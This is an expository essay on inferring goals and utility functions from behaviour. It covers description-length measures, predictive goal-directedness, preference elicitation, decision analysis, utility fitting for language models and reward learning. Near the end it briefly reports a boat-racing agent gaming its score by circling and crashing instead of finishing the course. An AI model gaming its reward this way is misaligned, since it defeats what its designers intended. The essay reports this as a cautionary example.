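Suppose an agent in a maze of 100 by 100 squares always takes the shortest route to the exit. A table of its behaviour lists one of four moves for each of the 10,000 squares. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 20,000 bits. We could also describe the agent with a utility function that subtracts one unit for every step it takes before it reaches the exit. Writing this function only requires naming the exit, which takes about 14 bits. A planning program can work out the moves from the exit and a map of the maze, and the same program works for every maze. If each square had its own unrelated reward, a list of the rewards would be about as long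 as the table of moves.

The 14 bits look less impressive if we also have to supply the map. There are 19,800 places where a wall could stand between two neighbouring squares, so an arbitrary map takes 19,800 bits. Adding the 14 bits for the exit makes 19,814, hardly less than the table takes. In a maze with only one route between any two squares, the table already contains the map, because the moves it lists go through every gap between the walls.

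The saving is therefore large only if we already have the map or can use it more than once. For example, tables for ten agents heading for ten different squares would take 200,000 bits, but one map and ten destinations would take less than 20,000.

### Paying for what the function leaves open

A very short utility function may fit an agent only because it fits every agent. For example, a function that is always 0 takes almost no bits to write, and every possible behaviour maximises it. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* therefore adds a specification cost, the average number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that maximise the function.

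The table compares three functions for a maze where every square has a single best move. It leaves out the map and the fixed programs, and measures behaviour by the table of moves.

| Utility function | Length in bits | Specification cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | about 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Get to the exit quickly | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Make exactly the moves in the table | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

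Specifying an agent's behaviour also takes extra bits when the agent has several equally good ways to reach its goal. In an empty hall of the same size, with the exit in a corner, 9,801 squares have two equally good moves. Describing the agent's choices on those squares takes another 9,801 bits if they follow no pattern, but only a few if it always goes north when it can.

The post calls the difference between the two kinds of description the agent's telos, after the Greek word for purpose:

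telos = (length of behaviour + C) − (length of utility function + specification cost)

C is the small, fixed extra length needed to turn a description of behaviour into the trivial utility function. That function is always available, so telos can't be negative. A calculator has almost no telos, because its only plausible goal is to give the right answer to each sum, and describing that goal takes as long as describing what the calculator does. The post's example of very high telos is an imaginary machine that responds to every obstacle with a new plan for making more paperclips. The post places humans in between, because a list of evolved habits may describe them nearly as briefly as any utility function.

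These comparisons depend on how we measure the length of a description of behaviour. "Do whatever is best for this utility function" describes behaviour, and it is longer than the utility function only by the length of the planner and of the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. For the moves in the maze, the shortest program may well be the planner with the exit written into it. If we allow such descriptions, the gap of nearly 20,000 bits shrinks to the length of the planning program, and the paperclip machine's behaviour may have a short description too.

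The same objection doesn't quite apply to the post's own planner, because no program can run it. The planner forms expectations by Solomonoff induction, which considers every environment that a program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But the utility function then has to make the agent's behaviour exactly optimal by a standard that few real machines could meet, so it would have to treat any mistake the paperclip machine makes as a preference.

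A stricter definition, from a discussion of whether behaviour alone can reveal goals, avoids the first problem by also counting computation. It gives each program a cost, C, that combines its length with the memory it uses and the logarithm of the time it takes. An agent then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that every policy π that does at least as well as the agent satisfies

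C(π) ≥ C(U) + D + g

Here D measures how far the beliefs depart from a neutral starting point, so that we can't explain the agent's behaviour just by giving it strange beliefs, such as that any other move would lead to disaster. The trivial utility function doesn't help either, because it takes about as long to describe as the behaviour it copies, which leaves g near zero.

An agent can score well on this definition because finding the best moves may be much harder than recognising success. Suppose the agent in the maze can see the map. Any policy that matches the agent must either store the moves or search for them. But the definition counts only the logarithm of the running time, because trying every string of n bits should count about as much as writing n bits down. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a search of a million steps adds only 20 bits. The agent's g is then much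 smaller than the table's 20,000 bits suggested.

It also depends on the goal we choose. In a maze without loops, you can always get out by keeping your right hand on the wall, and a very short program can do this. If utility depends only on getting out eventually, this program does as well as the best planner, so the planner's g is close to zero. The planner can have a higher g only if the utility function rewards speed, as this definition does by discounting later rewards.

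### Predicting what the agent does

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour, rather than how much it shortens a description of that behaviour. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. We measure how strongly this suggests that the mouse wants the cheese by comparing its moves with the predictions of a model in which it does.

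A model that expected perfect success would be no good, since a single mistake would refute it. So for each possible success rate, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, such a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably the mouse gets what it wants. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect success. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse, which here makes the probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual move, minus the same average for a model that guesses at random:

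(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5

With natural logarithms this is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give that mouse a negative score instead.

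Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels the doubling. This suits a theory in which utilities have no fixed unit. The score also can't be positive for a utility function that depends only on things the agent can't affect.

If we don't know what the agent wants, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that predicts best. This brings back the trivial function, since a function of the agent's own moves can predict those moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the moves themselves. Afriat's restriction was similar, since it let utility depend on the drinks but not on the day. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues combines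 prediction with such a penalty, by giving shorter utility functions a higher prior probability, and then calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device".

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a grid world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy now scored lower for the actual goal, because reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. But when they used a neural network to search for the most predictive utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted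 its behaviour better than the function it had maximised.

The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can therefore be narrower than its real goal, or a step towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one.

The measure has other limits. The score depends on how finely we divide the variables, and a strong goal can get a low score if we leave out the variable it concerns. Two agents that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that the agent has none.

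### An agent that always goes left

A simple way to test these measures is to apply them to an agent that always does the same thing. Suppose a mouse goes left whatever it sees. Few people would say that it is pursuing a goal, but "go left" is a very short description of its behaviour. If a short description were enough to show that an agent has a goal, this mouse would count as strongly goal-directed.

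A system that always goes left arguably doesn't have going left as a goal, because it does nothing to make sure it can keep going left. If someone put a wall in its way, it would walk into the wall. Its supposed goal also concerns only its own moves, while people usually have goals about the world around them.

Telos gives the right answer for the mouse. The utility function "1 for each move to the left" is short, but so is a description of the behaviour, so their lengths are almost the same. The definition that counts computation also gives the right answer, for a similar reason. The mouse's own policy performs as well as the mouse does, so g can't be greater than the computation that policy uses, which is tiny.

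The prediction measure gives a mouse that always goes left different scores in different corridors. If the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, the mouse goes towards it half the time, so the best model is a random mouse and the score is zero. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse always gets it and scores one bit, the same as a mouse that looks for cheese. We would have to move the cheese to tell the two mice apart. If we let utility depend on the mouse's moves, the mouse that always goes left gets the highest possible score in either corridor, as does any other agent that never acts at random.

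### Dividing behaviour into goals and planning

So far we have mostly assumed that the agent plans well, or fails only at random. People make systematic mistakes, so to learn what someone wants we also have to learn how she plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether we could discover both at once by looking for the shortest explanation of her behaviour.

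They describe a person by a reward function, which says what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair fits if the planner turns the reward function into what she actually does. Suppose Ruth is in the maze and walks to the exit, with a few wrong turns. All of these pairs fit her walk:

| What she wants | How she plans | What would help her |
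|---|---|---|
| to get out | well, with a few lapses | a shorter way out |
| nothing | she makes these moves whatever she wants | nothing |
| to make exactly these moves | she takes the move with the highest immediate reward | letting her carry on |
| to avoid exactly these moves | she takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | any other move |
| to stay in the maze | as badly as she plans well in the top row | a locked exit |

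The three middle rows are the absurd pairs that Mindermann and Armstrong use in their argument. They contain only a description of Ruth's moves and a few extra symbols, with no reference to the exit. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce those moves, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of them. The absurd pairs are therefore always within a small constant of the shortest possible length. The pair in the last row is the top row with a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner, so it is almost exactly as long as the top row.

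Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to include how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an unrelated high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair has to contain such details for every situation. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and people, and with how someone asks the question. Slovic and Tversky's participants, for instance, disagreed about whether Allais's choices were mistakes. If Ruth's behaviour doesn't determine these judgements, we have to add them.

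This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help her. Even if we know everything she would do in every situation, we can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about how she plans. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason. Excluding the three absurd pairs would take only a couple of bits, but others almost as absurd would then be among the shortest.

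### Could Occam's razor be enough?

One critic replies that the sensible pair, however long, may still be the shortest that produces the same behaviour. If Ruth's moves result from her goals and her way of planning, the shortest description of those moves might consist of those goals and that planner. Each absurd pair contains a description of her moves, so it would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra symbols. A search for the shortest pair would therefore find the sensible one first.

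The critic adds that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and we could always replace these with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. If we can reject this replacement by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, perhaps we can reject the absurd accounts of Ruth the same way.

The reply exposes a gap in Mindermann and Armstrong's argument, because they don't prove that the sensible pair is longer. They point to its complexity, but the shortest description of Ruth's moves may be just as complex. The comparison with physics is less convincing. We could predict everything Ruth does from the shortest description of her behaviour, without dividing it into goals and planning. That description might not divide neatly into those two parts, since the behaviour is produced by a brain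 with many parts. People could disagree about which parts of the brain contained her goals.

The pair with the minus signs is a harder problem for the critic. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, this one is only a few bits longer. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a pair three bits longer still has an eighth of the sensible pair's weight. A different programming language could make it the shorter of the two. Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't help, because both pairs predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life.

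This doesn't matter for predicting Ruth. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's reason for attributing goals to people, which is to predict them, from the aim of finding out what they want so that we can satisfy it. Any row of the table will predict where Ruth will be in ten minutes, but someone deciding whether to unlock the exit has to choose one row.

### Shorter descriptions of the world

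In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, johnswentworth (2021) proves that an agent who maximises expected utility also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe the state of the world, in a code that we choose to fit the agent's utilities. This theorem is about the length of a description of the world, not of the agent's preferences.

Efficient codes use short words for common things, as Morse code does with a single dot for the letter E. If an outcome has probability P, the best code gives it a word of −log₂ P bits. The proof turns utilities into probabilities, so that better outcomes get higher probabilities and therefore shorter words. For any positive number α, let

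P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / S, where S is the sum of 2^(αu(y)) over all outcomes y

The word for x then has log₂ S − αu(x) bits. For a lottery L, the average length is

average length = log₂ S − α × EU(L)

Since log₂ S is the same for every lottery, the lottery with the highest expected utility has the shortest average description.

With α = 4, Ruth's cities get these words. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over long messages.)

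| | Utility | Probability in the code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Dublin | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0.04 | 4.72 |

An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam takes 2.72 bits on average, and an even chance of Bangkok or Dublin takes 3.02. Ruth prefers the first gamble, which already followed from her expected utilities of 0.5 for the first and 0.425 for the second.

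The report of where Ruth ends up gets shorter here, but the theorem doesn't require her utility function to be short. It also applies to the trivial function for a calculator, if we reserve the short words for histories in which the calculator gives its usual answers. So the theorem can't help us decide whether a utility function is informative about an agent.

johnswentworth finds the theorem useful because it gives utilities a meaning beyond a ranking. The average length is the sum of two parts, the uncertainty about the outcome and a measure of how far its probabilities are from those in the code. An agent that can't reduce the uncertainty can therefore only try to make the world match the code's probabilities. Ruth can reduce it. If she matched the probabilities in the table, the average report would take 1.35 bits, but if she simply goes to Cardiff it takes 0.72. (Several commenters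 point out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already used almost the same mathematics in his theory of how agents perceive and act.)

If utility has no upper limit, as when every extra paperclip is worth one more unit, S is infinite and every code word is infinitely long. johnswentworth answers that we can still say how many more bits one outcome takes than another, and that only these differences affect the choice.

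Another commenter doubts that the number of bits measures anything important. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone likes a random three quarters of them. Ensuring that the world is in a state he likes reduces its description from 100 bits to 99.58, however much he cares. johnswentworth replies that the reduction should be small, because someone who likes most states is easy to satisfy.

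The commenter then imagines ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten holes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Both wishes narrow down the positions of the rocks equally, but lifting them to the top takes much more work. johnswentworth answers that the work matters because the energy could have served other purposes, so the description of the world should include those purposes. The commenter isn't persuaded, because a charged battery has fewer possible states than the waste heat it turns into. By that count, a person who leaves the battery alone may narrow down the world more than one who uses it to move the rocks.

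## What is a short utility function good for?

A person can use a short utility function to work out what to choose in hard cases from what she chooses in easy ones. Other people can use it to predict what she will do, or to pass her goal on to someone who has to pursue it in a different place. These uses don't require first settling whether the function reveals her real goals.

### Hard choices from easy ones

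Decision analysts advise people and organisations on complicated choices. In *Decision Analysis*, an overview for non-specialists, Keeney calls their method "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to handle informally. The analyst asks the client simple questions, fits a utility function to the answers, and uses it to compare options the client finds hard to compare directly.

Suppose Ruth has to choose between two gambles:

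- G pays $1,000 with probability 0.4, $400 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.3.
- H pays $700 with probability 0.5, $400 with probability 0.3 and $150 with probability 0.2.

G pays $520 on average and H pays $500, but H always pays something. An analyst sets u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, and asks Ruth three easier questions. In each, she names the sure amount she would find as good as a gamble with an even chance of paying either of two other amounts.

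| Even chance of | Equally good sure amount | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0 or $1,000 | $400 | u(400) = 0.5 |
| $0 or $400 | $150 | u(150) = 0.25 |
| $400 or $1,000 | $700 | u(700) = 0.75 |

The expected utilities are then

EU(G) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55

EU(H) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.575

so the analyst recommends H. When Ruth chose between her competition tickets, the rule only repeated her ranking, because we had fitted Bangkok's utility to that ranking. Here the numbers come from other questions, so she can learn something from them if she hasn't already ranked G and H.

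To take this as advice, she has to accept the independence axiom, which lets us replace each prize with a chance of $1,000 that she considers equally good. H then becomes a 57.5% chance of $1,000 and G a 55% chance. She must also trust her answers to the simple questions more than any attraction she feels towards G. If she still prefers G, she could decide that one of her simple answers was wrong.

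A fairly small error in the utility function could change which gamble has the higher expected utility. Both gambles have the same chance of $400, so its utility cancels, and H ranks higher only if 0.5u(700) + 0.2u(150) is more than 0.4. With u(150) at 0.25, G ranks higher if u(700) is below 0.7.

The analyst can test Ruth's answers with a fourth question. An even chance of $150 or $700 has a utility of 0.5, so she should find it as good as $400. If she names $450 instead, she has to change at least one of her four answers.

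Howard Raiffa, who helped to found decision analysis, recommended this kind of check. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), he recalls collecting probability judgements from experts with his colleague Robert Schlaifer and some of their students. Many of the experts were engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The group learned to ask each question in both directions and to discuss any conflict between the answers openly with the expert. They told the experts to expect such conflicts and to treat them as a reason to think harder. The experts were also too sure of themselves. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value half the time, but did so only about a third of the time.

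Savage answered the complaint that nobody should build a logical structure on such poor data by saying, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." This is a good reply to someone who would otherwise ignore expert judgement altogether, but it gives less support to a recommendation that rests on a difference of 0.025.

Raiffa used the method when Harvard offered him a job in 1957. He and his wife compared Harvard with Columbia on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily. In 1964 he spent a summer reviewing reports at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and found that many neglected conflicts between objectives or left out objectives that were hard to measure. His work on this problem led to the textbook with Keeney that sets out when an additive utility function is justified.

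Raiffa later thought he had "completely missed the boat" in his 1968 book on decision analysis. He was so taken with the mathematics that he said very little about how to identify a problem, list the objectives and think of alternatives. These steps come before any utility function, and a mistake in them can do more damage than a wrong number in the function. For example, asking Ruth only about salaries would not have shown that she also cares about her working hours.

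### Answers that depend on the question

Ruth's first answer involved four quantities: a sure $400, a better prize of $1,000, a worse prize of $0 and a probability of one half. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) points out that an analyst can fix any three of these and ask for the fourth. If people maximised expected utility, all four methods would give the same utility function. Analysts usually ask for the sure amount, as Ruth's did, or for the probability.

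Hershey and colleagues compared 28 utility functions from five earlier studies. Each function had one part for results below a target, such as losses, and another for results above it.

| Question asked for | Functions | Risk-seeking below the target | Cautious above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sure amount | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| the probability | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The two methods led to nearly opposite conclusions about how people take risks. But the participants and the subject of the questions also differed between the studies, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

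Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) removed this doubt in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* by asking the same people both kinds of question. Suppose Ruth says that $400 is as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If we later ask her what chance of $1,000 would be as good as $400 for certain, she should say 50%. In all four of their experiments, people's answers to such pairs of questions were seriously inconsistent.

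Random mistakes couldn't explain the pattern. Hershey and Schoemaker suggest that when a question fixes the sure amount, people think of that amount as already theirs. Ruth then sees the gamble as a chance to gain $600 or lose $400, and she might want a 60% chance of winning before she accepts it. u(400) would then be 0.5 by one method and 0.6 by the other. Risk weights like Buchak's don't explain the difference either, because the same probability gets the same weight in both methods, so Ruth would still have to answer 50%.

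Hershey and colleagues discuss five choices an analyst makes and show that each can change the utility function. Besides choosing between these two questions, the analyst chooses the probabilities and the size of the prizes, and whether the gambles involve gains, losses or both. She can ask people to take on a risk or to pay someone else to take it, and she can describe the same gamble in different words. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) adds that showing people a number to start from can reverse the direction of the error.

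The problem remains in larger studies. Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, measured the risk preferences of 1,507 people with six methods. Even people's rankings were inconsistent across methods, so someone who looked more cautious than most by one method might look less cautious than most by another. This was partly because people didn't use the same strategy throughout.

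*Lottery Equivalents* proposes a way to reduce some of these errors. Ruth's second and third questions both used the $400 from her first answer, so a mistake there would have affected all her utilities. Her questions also compared a gamble with a sure amount, and people seem to value certainty for its own sake, as in Allais's example. The analyst could instead have her compare two gambles, by asking what chance of $1,000 is as good as a 50% chance of $400. If Ruth says 25%, then 0.5 × u(400) = 0.25, so u(400) is again 0.5.

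An analyst who has used two methods can also check whether they lead to the same advice. If u(700) is 0.75 by one method and 0.68 by the other, Ruth should take H according to the first and G according to the second. The two gambles are then too close to choose between on the basis of her answers, and the analyst should say so. If G had paid $1,000 with a probability of only 0.2, H would have been the better choice by either method.

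### What an insurance buyer does next

An adviser wants to know what Ruth should choose, but an economist may only want to predict what people like her will choose. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, discuss a man who insures his house. Saying that he likes buying insurance policies fits what he did but doesn't help us predict what else he will do. If we say instead that he dislikes risk, we can also predict how he will invest his money and whether he will insure his car and his boat.

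A one-parameter utility function makes such predictions exact. Suppose he would pay at most $170 to insure his house against a 1% chance of losing $10,000. If x is the change in his wealth, the function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10,000)

fits this answer. We can then calculate the most he would pay for two other policies. All three cover the same average loss of $100.

| | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Most he would pay |
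|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1% | $10,000 | $170 |
| Car | 2% | $5,000 | $129 |
| Boat | 0.5% | $20,000 | $314 |

We used only the first row to find the function, so its predictions in the other two rows could turn out to be wrong. The description "He likes insurance" doesn't predict a price for either policy.

The man also plays poker with his friends, although the function implies that he should refuse every fair bet. Dekel and Lipman wouldn't abandon the model for this, because we knew that he cares about more than money, and we could add the pleasure of an evening with friends if we needed to. They would also keep the main idea if choices like Allais's made some of the predictions about insurance wrong, because a theory without the independence axiom can still include a dislike of risk. Rabin's warning applies to this function too, so we shouldn't use it for very large bets.

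Such repairs have a limit, since we can find a utility function to fit any behaviour if we may choose freely what utility depends on. Dekel and Lipman point out that if we add an adjustment for every surprising choice, the model no longer helps us understand the man. It also predicts well only in situations very close to the ones we have already seen.

Dekel and Lipman imagine a black box that is given every relevant fact about a choice and always predicts correctly what a person will do. They doubt that it would be as useful as a simple model, and they compare a completely accurate model to a map on a scale of one inch to the inch. An insurer who wanted to design the most profitable policy would have to try every possible policy on the box, because she wouldn't know what its predictions depended on. With the person's utility function, she can see that for the same average loss he will pay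 more for insurance when the loss is larger and rarer.

This argument is weaker now that a computer can put millions of questions to a fast model. The insurer could search through many policies without understanding the man at all. But she would still need a reason to trust the black box about a policy unlike any it had been tested on. Dekel and Lipman assume a perfect black box in their example, but real ones aren't guaranteed to be perfect.

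### How well do simple models predict?

Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a way to measure what a simple model misses in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). Some of people's behaviour is unpredictable from the information we have, so even the best possible model makes errors. They therefore compare a model with a naive guess and with the best prediction that the data allow:

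completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error)

If the naive guess has an error of 100, the best possible prediction 40 and the model 43, the model achieves 57 of the possible 60 points of error reduction, so its completeness is 95%. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory was about 95% complete at predicting the sure amounts people consider as good as simple gambles. This theory, by Kahneman and Tversky, measures utility in gains and losses and also adjusts the probabilities, so it takes a little longer to describe than expected utility.

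A model can also score well because it would fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore measure how restrictive a model is by generating imaginary data that obey only some basic rules, such as that people prefer more money, and seeing how closely the model can fit them. Cumulative prospect theory has only a few parameters, but it could fit much of the imaginary data too. Its 95% is therefore less impressive than it would be for a model that could fit only real people's choices.

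Simple gambles may also make simple models look better than they are. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems, each with two gambles, and used neural networks to find the best version of several theories. The best utility function they found for expected utility theory predicted choices less accurately than more flexible theories did. With enough data, the most accurate network valued each gamble partly by what the other one offered, which no fixed utility function for gambles can do.

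Peterson and colleagues then used the network to develop a theory that people can read. In this theory, a person has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and how much each one counts depends on the problem. The theory predicted nearly as well as the network. Dekel and Lipman had foreseen this use in a footnote, where they suggest that economists with a perfect black box would compare their simple models with it.

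Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a black box that predicts a much wider range of behaviour. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the behaviour of people it hadn't been trained on better than the psychologists' own models did. Like Peterson and colleagues, Binz and colleagues used their model to improve a short, readable account of how people choose, in this case between products with several ratings.

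Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, object that good predictions don't make Centaur a theory of the mind. In a test of short-term memory, for example, it could recall far more digits than any person can. This failure matters less if we only want predictions for experiments like the old ones. But it supports Dekel and Lipman's worry about new situations, because we couldn't have predicted it from Centaur's earlier success.

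These results count against expected utility as the most accurate model of choice, but they are more encouraging for short models in general, since researchers in two of the studies used the black box to find one. The insurer may still do well with her one-parameter function if she checks it against some actual sales.

### When do choices determine the function?

All these models use a limited number of choices, and we have seen two functions that agreed about every job Ruth had compared but disagreed about the next one. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study when this problem disappears as the number of choices grows. In their setup, an experimenter, Alice, offers Bob two options at a time, and he picks one.

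His picks alone never rule out that he is indifferent between all the options, just as the shopper's purchases didn't until we required utility to rise with more goods. Alice therefore has to assume something about Bob's preferences before she starts, and Chambers and colleagues show that three conditions are enough for a broad range of options:

1. Her questions eventually come close to every possible option, and she compares every pair of the options she uses.
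2. The preferences she considers have no broad regions of indifference. If Bob ranks x at least as high as y, there must be options as close as we like to x and y of which he strictly prefers the first.
3. A sequence of preferences that she considers possible can't approach one that she has ruled out.

If some preference she considers possible fits Bob's choices at every stage, then the preferences she picks to fit them will approach the same one, no matter how she picks them.

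Chambers and colleagues show what can happen without the third condition. Suppose Bob always prefers more money, and Alice offers him sums between $0 and $1 but never $0 itself. If her smallest offer so far was one cent, his choices also fit a man who likes $0 as much as $1, dislikes half a cent most of all, and likes each larger sum better than the last. If she then offers a tenth of a cent, she can still fit his choices by assuming that his least favourite sum is even smaller. She can keep doing this forever without learning that Bob likes $0 least. She avoids this problem if she considers only people who always prefer more money.

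In a second version of the experiment, Bob sometimes makes mistakes, but he chooses the option he prefers more than half the time. Alice draws her questions at random and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. As she asks more questions, this preference very probably comes close to his real one. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes or on which questions.

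Recovering his utility function takes a little more. In *Recovering utility* (2023), Chambers and colleagues argue that economists rely too much on proofs that a utility function is unique, since such a proof doesn't ensure that estimates from finite data approach it. If we divide Ruth's utilities for the four cities by a thousand and add 5, the results, from 5 for Amsterdam to 5.001 for Cardiff, still represent her preferences over lotteries exactly. The same is true if we divide by larger and larger numbers, but the utilities all approach 5, as if she didn't care where she went. Fixing the utilities of the best and worst outcomes prevents this. For options that pay money, Chambers and colleagues prove that if we do this and assume that people like more money, recovering the preferences also recovers the utilities in many standard theories.

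The number of choices this takes can be enormous. Chambers and colleagues give a guarantee for options described by d amounts, such as payments on d different dates, when a small change in an option never changes its utility much. To halve the error that the guarantee allows, we need 4ᵈ times as many choices. That is four times as many for one amount, 64 times for three, and about a million times for ten. In practice we may need far fewer, especially if we can assume a simple form such as an additive function, but then we are relying on that assumption for something the data can't establish.

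### Utilities for language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. They asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a large collection described in text. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread. The further apart two outcomes' averages are, the more often the model should choose the one with the higher average. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose that outcome about 84% of the time.

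Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utilities of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues used these utilities to work out how a model would trade one thing for another. They reported, for instance, that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put different values on lives in different countries.

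Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such results measure stable values. They found that language models' answers to such questions changed a great deal with the format. They also argue that forcing a model to choose between two answers can make it look more biased than when it can also give a neutral answer.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to deal with part of this problem by asking about each pair in both orders and treating a model that always chose the first answer as close to indifferent. Their utilities also predicted choices that weren't used to fit them, which wouldn't have been possible if the answers were random. The results are therefore good evidence of a pattern in how the models answer one kind of question, but much weaker evidence of how a model would act outside a questionnaire, just as Ruth's answers about sure amounts didn't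 settle what she would say about probabilities.

### Taking a goal to a new place

A list of actions is often useless in a new place. Someone who knows the way to the station as "left, right, second left" can't use those directions from a different hotel, but she can still use the goal "get to the station" if she has a map. In artificial intelligence, researchers call a rule for what to do in each situation a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote in 2000 that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the most succinct and transferable way to define a task.

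Mindermann and Armstrong agree that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy, especially for tasks that require planning. They say it is better to learn what a person wants than to copy what she does when the machine has to outperform her, work in a new environment, or be understandable to people.

A short reward function can still be the wrong one. One program learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It never finished the course, because it scored more by going round in circles, crashing as it went.

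Pieter Abbeel and Ng suggested in 2004 that a machine could avoid this by learning from an expert. In their example, people know how to drive but find it hard to say how much each consideration matters. So Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, with weights that only the driver's behaviour reveals. Their program looks for a policy that matches the expert's average for each feature. Equal averages give equal weighted sums, so such a policy does as well as the expert whatever the weights are, and the program doesn't have to find them.

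This works on the roads where the expert drove, but on a new road the weights matter. Suppose a driver cares only about how long a trip takes and how many minutes she spends too close to the car in front. One reward function subtracts 1 for each minute of the trip and 3 more for each minute too close. A second subtracts 10 more, instead of 3, for each minute too close.

| | Minutes | Minutes too close | Reward with 3 | Reward with 10 |
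|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old road, route A | 20 | 1 | −23 | −30 |
| Old road, route B | 19 | 3 | −28 | −49 |
| New road, route C | 20 | 1 | −23 | −30 |
| New road, route D | 15 | 2 | −21 | −35 |

Her choice of route A on the old road fits both functions. On the new road, the first function ranks D highest and the second ranks C highest. A machine that had data only on her old-road choices couldn't predict which she would want.

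Watching the driver on more roads would help. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed that if a person always acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can determine their reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. If the driver makes systematic mistakes, more roads may not be enough, just as watching Ruth in the maze for longer didn't let us separate her goals from her planning.
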